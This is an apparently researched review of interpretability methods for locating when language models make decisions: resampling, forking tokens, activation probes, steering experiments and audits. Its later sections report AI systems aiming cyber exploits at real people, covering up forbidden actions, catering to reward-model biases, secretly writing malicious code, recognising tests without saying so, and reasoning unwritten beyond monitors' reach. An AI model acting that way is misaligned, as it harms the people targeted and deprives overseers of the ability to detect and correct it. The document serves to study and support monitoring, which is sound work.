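In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) isolate the prompt's influence through the model's internal activations by keeping a response fixed instead of regenerating it. They change the prompt and compare the predicted probabilities of each next token, which avoids sampling noise. They then train a small module to reproduce the difference by editing the residual stream, and use its edits to locate the positions that matter. They apply this method to Gemma-4-E4B and a Qwen3-based DeepSeek model to study suggestions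 that the reasoning does not acknowledge.

In another experiment, Macar and colleagues spread the sampling over many traces. Qwen3-8B read résumés and decided whether to offer an interview. For each résumé and each version of the candidate's name, the researchers generated 500 traces, resampled only once from each sentence, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. Sentences calling the candidate overqualified strongly lowered the chance of an interview. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had a tiny effect, because the earlier text had already determined the decision.

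### Tokens where the outcome forks

A single word can also redirect a trace. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, resampled answers from GPT-3.5 at every token. At each position t, they tried the alternative tokens w that had a probability of at least 5%, generated 30 continuations from each, and calculated

o(t) = Σ p(w) o(t, w), summed over the tokens w

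where o(t, w) is the distribution of final answers after token w. A forking token is one where this distribution changes abruptly.

One question required the model to identify an actress born on June 19, 1972. The most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, the correct one, until the model wrote "Mia". After that, nearly all continuations gave the answer Mia Sara. Other abrupt changes came at tokens with no obvious importance, such as an opening parenthesis. Bigelow and colleagues tested 30 questions per task and found at least one abrupt change in 63% of answers on a task about joining letters, 43% on exam questions and none on coin flips.

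If two likely next tokens lead to different final answers, the state before them had not determined the answer, as with the frog and the duck in the animal test. That state may still have encoded some planning for both continuations.

Finding forks reliably takes many samples. Analyzing one GPT-3.5 answer took about a million tokens, and *Forking Fast* (2026) notes that with fewer samples it is hard to distinguish sharp changes from noise. It proposes a statistical model that assumes long stable stretches separated by sudden changes. Looking for positions where the next-token prediction is uncertain takes less compute, but *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) shows that this often picks out choices that don't matter, such as "company" versus "company's". *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) instead trained linear probes on activations partway through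 a trace. The probes predicted the probability of later behaviors much better than simple baselines. Such probes could help choose where to resample, but they don't identify which sentence caused the behavior.

### Chaining attributions through the text

Walker and Ewetz estimate the written route without generating any new text. They start with any method that scores how much each generated token depends on every earlier token, including other generated ones. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that each token's scores sum to 1. They then add up the influence along chains of every length, using the same sum that ranks nodes in an attribution graph, but with tokens or sentences instead of features.

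Suppose an answer draws 0.7 of its score from a reasoning step, 0.1 from prompt sentence 1 and 0.2 from prompt sentence 2. The reasoning step draws 0.8 of its score from sentence 1 and 0.2 from sentence 2. Sentence 2 seems twice as important to the answer as sentence 1 if we count only direct scores. Including influence through the reasoning step raises sentence 1's score to 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66 and sentence 2's to 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.34.

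Walker and Ewetz tested this with five scoring methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added, chaining improved the coverage of the relevant sentences in 17 of 20 comparisons, with the average gain of 40% mentioned earlier. When they deleted the top-ranked prompt sentences and measured the drop in the output's probability, the average gain was 16% on arithmetic and 11% on two other tasks. Coverage improved most for methods that replace sentences and, on some models, hardly at all for gradient methods.

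Discarding negative scores keeps the sums stable, but a sentence that steers the model away from a mistake may get no credit. The method also describes only the trace the model wrote. It cannot show that the model would have reached the same answer through different reasoning, so it does not replace resampling.

### Comparing a partial trace with a fresh start

Resampling compares one sentence with its alternatives. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) compares continuing a partial trace with starting again from the beginning, using two small reasoning models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 mathematics problems. Bulut cut each trace at several points and generated four continuations of limited length. Results could improve at later cuts because the earlier text helped, or only because the remaining work now fit within the limit. To distinguish these explanations, he also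 ran fresh attempts with the same total number of tokens.

Only 1 of the 178 combinations of model and problem met his criteria for the partial trace providing something that a fresh start could not. However, the middle of a trace could have made a difference in only 51 of them, because the models never solved 84 and solved another 43 almost immediately. In nine cases where long partial traces and fresh attempts had exactly equal token budgets, continuing the trace always did better. Longer fresh attempts usually caught up, so the earlier reasoning mostly saved tokens.

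This is compatible with a single sentence having a large effect. Sentence 13 changed the course of that trace, but the same conversion might have appeared in the first line of a fresh attempt.

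## Evidence on decisions made before the reasoning is written

An AI agent acts by writing commands that run programs called tools, which can, for example, search the web or delete a file. A reasoning model writes its reasoning before the command, but it may have chosen the command before writing any of that reasoning. The order alone therefore doesn't show that the reasoning led to the command.

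### Three tests for locating a decision

Suppose a model writes twenty sentences of reasoning and then deletes a file. Three tests could each assign a position to that decision:

- Reading: the earliest position where a probe predicts the deletion better than the text so far does.
- Altering: the earliest position where changing the state there, and nowhere else, changes whether the model deletes the file.
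- Regenerating: the earliest point after which nearly all new continuations end the same way.

Regenerating text, probing states and altering states can place the same decision at different positions. Suppose a model deletes the file in 60% of fresh attempts, and in 98% of attempts that continue from sentence 8, "This folder looks unused." Regenerating places the decision at sentence 8. A probe at the pre-generation position, the last position of the prompt, may already show that deletion is more likely on this prompt than on most others. Altering the state at the last word of sentence 8 may have no effect, because later positions can still attend to the rest of the sentence.

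Regenerating can also give the earliest of the three positions. A model that multiplies two long numbers step by step may reach the same answer in every attempt. The answer then counts as settled before the first word under this test, even though the model works it out only as it writes and no state in the prompt contains it.

The evidence for an early decision is therefore most convincing when all three tests point to the same early position. The two main studies of the question ran the reading test at the pre-generation position, but neither altered that position alone.

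### Tool calls at the pre-generation position

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained linear probes to predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool. They tested two open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. In the first, When2Call, each prompt contains a request and a list of tools, which may be empty. Calling a tool is right for about 57% of the prompts. For the others, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or say that it cannot help. The second benchmark, built from BFCL, mixes requests that match an available tool with requests that do not.

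The metric for the probes was AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen run with a tool call than to a randomly chosen run without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. At the pre-generation position, the AUROC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth.

The AUROC of separate probes at later positions dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then climbed to nearly 1 by the end. The predictions before the reasoning and at its end matched in more than 80% of cases. If both probes predicted a tool call for 57% of prompts but were otherwise unrelated, they would agree 51% of the time. The early state is therefore informative, but the prediction changed during the reasoning in up to a fifth of cases.

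Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that thinking introduces uncertainty, which would explain the dip. The dip could also come from where the probes read. The last token of the prompt and the token that closes the reasoning are the same in every run, while the token 5% of the way through the reasoning could be almost anything. The decision may be harder to read with a linear probe from such varied states. In that case, the model would still have access to the information, since later positions can attend to the prompt.

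A much simpler model shows a similar pattern. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a 3-million-parameter transformer on a puzzle in which it combines six numbers to reach a target and can back out of dead ends. The AUROC of probes predicting whether the final answer would be right also dipped slightly near the start, then rose steadily to about 0.94.

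### A decision or a suitable tool?

The probe may have detected something simpler than a decision, such as whether the prompt offers a suitable tool. Suppose half of the prompts offer one, and the model calls a tool on 95% of those prompts and 5% of the others. A probe that detects only whether a suitable tool is available would then predict tool calls with an AUROC of 0.95. This objection applies especially to the BFCL test because it combines one set of prompts with matching tools and another without them.

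The model probably uses the presence of a suitable tool when it decides whether to call one, but it could represent that fact about the prompt without having chosen anything. One control would be a classifier given only the request and the tool list. Another would be to test the probe only on prompts that offer a suitable tool, where the model sometimes calls it and sometimes doesn't.

Running the same prompt many times would be a fairer test. Suppose the model calls a tool in 60 of 100 runs. Its state before generation is the same in every run, so a probe there could at best predict the 60% rate. Once the model starts writing, the runs diverge, and a probe at a later position might predict which runs will call the tool. The earliest position where it does so better than a reader of the text so far would show when the state starts to encode a choice that the prompt had left open.

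### Steering the tool call

To test whether the signal affects behavior, Esakkiraja and colleagues subtracted the average pre-generation state in runs without a tool call from the average in runs with one. They added multiples of this vector to the model's states to encourage a call, or subtracted them to discourage one. Each test used 100 new prompts on which the model had originally done the opposite. These are the shares of decisions that changed at the greatest strength:

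| Model and benchmark | From a tool call to none | From none to a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they steered with a vector for "true" and "false" taken from an unrelated logic task, with states of similar size. This changed no decisions in either model, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the model. However, they describe adding the unrelated vector during generation, but they added the tool vector while the model read the prompt as well, so the control was not perfectly matched.

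The strengths were also high, up to 12 times the average difference between the two kinds of run (30 times for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL), whereas Ma and Rui had changed rhymes with 1.5 times. At the lowest strengths, which were 4 times (10 times for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL), between 3% and 29% of the decisions changed.

The bigger problem is that Esakkiraja and colleagues took the vector from the pre-generation position but applied it throughout the prompt and at every token the model wrote. The experiment shows that the direction can change the decision, but not that the state at the pre-generation position does. Steering could have acted entirely on the reasoning, or on the first token of the command.

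One of their comparisons suggests that the reasoning matters. Qwen3-4B can also answer without reasoning. At the greatest strength, the vector changed 26% to 62% of decisions with reasoning, but only 18% to 29% without it. If the model had fully decided before it began to reason, the reasoning should not have made the decision easier to reverse. With reasoning on, the vector acts at hundreds more positions, and each altered sentence becomes input for the next.

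A cleaner experiment would add the vector only at the pre-generation position, then let the model write without further intervention. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the state at that position in their animal test, the animal rarely changed. Tool calls might behave differently, but we can't determine that from the AUROC.

### Invented reasons

When steering reversed a decision, the written reasoning usually supported the new decision. In one example, the user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool set the volume. The model originally explained that it could not play music. Under steering, it wrote that the user might want the volume tool, then set the volume to 100.

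Esakkiraja and colleagues had two language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare the steered responses with the originals. The judges agreed on a category for 161 responses in which steering had added a tool call. In 108 of these, the steered model invented facts, settings or user wishes, and in 48 it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it on weak grounds. The judges also agreed on a category for 88 responses in which steering had removed a tool call. Only 4 of these fell into either of those two categories, and the model more often wavered or hesitated at length.

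This difference probably comes from the prompts. In many of the runs without a tool call, the prompt lacked a suitable tool or a necessary detail, so the model could hardly justify a call without inventing something. It could more easily find a reason not to call a tool. When Qwen3-4B had to look up a unisex salon in Pleasanton, steering led it to treat the missing state name as a problem and ask the user for more information.

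Longer reasoning did not always mean that steering had changed the model's decision. On When2Call, when steering pushed Qwen3-4B away from a tool call but the model still made the call, its reasoning was on average 2.3 times as long as before steering.

Esakkiraja and colleagues describe the invented reasons as rationalization, which implies that the decision changed before the text was written. But the text came before the tool call, so it may have caused the call. Steering could have made the model write that the user wanted the volume changed, and that sentence could then have led it to call the tool. One could separate the two explanations by giving the unsteered model the steered reasoning, and the steered model the original reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava separated the effects of hints in the same way. If the unsteered model calls the tool after this swap, the text is enough to produce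 the call and is not just a rationalization.

### Answers that precede the explanation

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether a probe could predict a model's answer to a yes-or-no question before the model wrote its reasoning. They used five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and no special training in reasoning. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the model's internal state at the colon. The answer options appeared in random order, so the probe had to predict "yes" or "no" and could not rely on a preference for option A.

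They also took 50 questions per model and task that the model had answered correctly, and replaced its reasoning with either three dots or a slightly edited version that implied the wrong answer. These are the ranges across the five models:

| Task | AUROC before the reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
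| Judging social behavior | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 0.81 to 0.96 | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning raised accuracy most. For Gemma 2 9B, reasoning raised accuracy on that task from 65% to 90%, but on anachronisms only from 87.4% to 87.8%. This supports the idea that the probes detect an answer the model can already work out without written reasoning.

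The other columns show that a probe can predict an answer before it is final. On anachronisms, the probes were almost perfect, yet misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers in every model. On sports statements, the probe for Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.96, but removing the reasoning changed 52% of the answers. By the regenerating test, these models' answers were not yet final at the colon.

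The mismatch is reversed for logical deduction, where the probe for Qwen 2.5 3B had an AUROC of only 0.69, but removing the reasoning changed none of the 50 answers. The information may have been present in a form that a simple probe can't detect, or the model may have worked out the answer at the positions after the three dots.

Cox and colleagues do not think the probes found a feature meaning "my answer is yes". When they projected the probe directions onto the vocabulary, the top words included general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms. The question about a soldier who speaks into an iPhone at Iwo Jima makes that concept relevant immediately. The probe may therefore detect an assessment of the question, from which the answer usually follows. Making that assessment is closer to deciding than detecting a suitable tool is, because the assessment is nearly the answer.

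### Where the steering acted

Cox and colleagues then added the probe direction to the model's states while it wrote. In every combination of model and task, this changed answers more often than adding random directions of the same size. The random directions also changed answers, at a rate that tended to level off at about 50%, as expected if the model were guessing. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, where random directions changed answers less often.

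As in the tool-call study, the vector came from the position before the reasoning but was added at other positions. Cox and colleagues added it at every position after the prompt, including those where the model gives its answer, but not at the colon. They acknowledge that steering may have influenced the final answer directly, and suggest stopping the steering before the model begins the final sentence.

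Some steered responses contained true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. In one example, Gemma 2 2B was given a prompt in which limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand. Its response repeated this and then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. Cox and colleagues argue that the reasoning cannot have produced such an answer, which seems right. But steering the answer token directly would have the same result, so these cases do not show that an early decision persisted through the reasoning.

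A judging model classified the reasoning in a sample of 200 answers that steering had changed. In 47, the steered model invented a premise that supported the new answer. In 40, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. In 108, the premises were false and the conclusion didn't follow, and the remaining 5 were sound. The 108 incoherent cases make up more than half of the sample, which suggests that steering often damaged the reasoning as well as redirecting it.

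Nwadike and colleagues found a readable signal, but steering did not consistently improve the model's reasoning. They tried directions for correct reasoning built in three ways, including direct optimization for right answers. A possible explanation is that a state may record that the current path cannot reach the target, and changing that record doesn't supply a better path. Steering a model's decision to call a tool is easier because the model can already take either action.

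### Reasoning models and performative reasoning

The evidence for early answers is weaker in GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Cox and colleagues found an AUROC above 0.9 only on anachronisms and much lower values on the other three tasks. Steering changed barely more answers than random directions did, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that training a model to reason makes its answer depend more on what it writes.

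The intervention may explain part of this result, though it would not explain the weak probes. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks. Esakkiraja and colleagues left this model out of their steering experiments because they thought its design needed a different technique.

Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict the same model's tool calls well before it began to reason, although the early predictions matched the final ones less often than in the two smaller models. Most of the model's answers, by contrast, could not be predicted in advance. Both results make sense if the early probe mainly detects what the prompt makes obvious. It may be obvious from a list of tools whether one fits, whereas the order of three books has to be deduced.

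*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana et al., 2026) studies "performative reasoning", in which a model keeps writing out its reasoning after its internal states indicate a belief about the answer. According to Esakkiraja and colleagues, the paper uses probes to distinguish early beliefs from continued visible reasoning, partly to avoid generating unnecessary tokens.

A probe can show that the remaining text is unnecessary for predicting the answer, but not that it has no influence. In the anachronism results, models usually gave the same answer without their reasoning but often followed misleading reasoning when they received it. Scalena and colleagues also found that later text had some influence on gpt-oss-20b's answers. Such text may be mostly for show but still able to correct or introduce a mistake.

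### Unwritten reasoning in newer models

All of these experiments used fairly small open models. The question has become more pressing for larger models because they can do more without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving model are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties have weakened faster than they expected.

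In one test without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models solved only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. If a model goes straight from the prompt to an action, investigators have no written reasoning to cut and regenerate, so they have to rely on reading and altering the model's internal states.

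In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigating such incidents often requires finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its context drove the decision. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

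An investigator can apply the three tests afterwards if she has the model and a full transcript. Because of the causal mask, running the transcript through the model again reproduces the states at every position, so she can look for the action in each one. She can also alter a state or cut the text at any position and let the model continue. She can't recover anything missing from the transcript this way, such as a deleted file that the model had read.

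### Audits of unspoken content

A probe requires examples of the behavior, which investigators may not have when an incident is new. The Jacobian lens doesn't need examples because it lists the words that a state tends to make the model produce. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports several safety audits that used it. The lens showed words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" when nothing in the model's output expressed them. In some tests of the model's behavior, it also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the situation as a test.

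When the researchers removed that representation, the model sometimes showed harmful behavior that it had not shown before. The absence of harmful behavior in such a test may therefore depend on the model representing the situation as unreal, without stating this in its output.

The audits also covered two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One catered to known biases in the reward models used in training, and the lens showed "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". Because the researchers already knew the right answer, these cases are useful checks but easier than a real investigation.

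After a base model was trained to be an assistant, the lens showed unspoken reactions, such as safety concerns, while the model was still processing the user's message. These reactions show that the prompt positions hold more than a record of the prompt, although the reactions are not decisions.

The strongest evidence of a link to later behavior is a training experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behavior also improved when it was not interrupted, and the lens then showed words such as "ethical" and "honest". Removing those representations undid most of the improvement, so the model was relying on content it did not write.

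An audit of a single incident is harder to interpret. A run with 400 positions, 40 layers and ten words per state gives 160,000 readouts, and an investigator who already knows how the run ended may find a suspicious word among them. The word "trick" before a harmful command is informative only if it appears less often before harmless ones, so the investigator needs similar runs where the model behaved well. The lens can also miss concepts that take more than one token to express, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases.

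Natural language autoencoders produce descriptions in full sentences, so they are not limited to single words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used theirs in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and other methods supported this. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than those without, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

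### Tracing a behavior instead of a word

Once an investigator has found a state that seems to represent the action, she will want to know what led to it. Most attribution methods start from the score of one output token. That works for a rhyming word or an article such as "a" or "an", but a model can delete a file with many different commands, and a deception may span several sentences with no decisive word.

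Attribution can start from a direction for the behavior instead. The investigator computes this direction, v, in the same way as the tool-call vector. For a new run, she measures how far the state z at position t and layer l points along v, and takes the gradient with respect to each earlier token's vector x(s):

score(s) = x(s) · ∂(v · z(t, l)) / ∂x(s)

This is gradient times input with v · z in place of a token's logit. A high score means the token at position s pushed the later state toward the behavior, regardless of which words the model then generated. The Jacobian Scopes apply the same idea at the top of the network.

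Applying the method to the tool-call direction could help show what the probe detects. An investigator could compare the scores of the request with those of the tool list, then replace a suitable tool with an unsuitable one and see whether v · z falls. If it falls by the same amount whether or not the model then calls a tool, the direction mostly tracks which tools are available.

The scores explain where the state lies along v, but they explain the behavior only if v affects it. For a direction like the one for correct reasoning in the number puzzle, the scores could accurately trace a signal that does not affect what the model does. The investigator should therefore first check that changing the state along v, at that position alone, changes the action. She can then replace the highest-scoring words in the prompt and regenerate the run many times to see how often the model still acts the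 same way.
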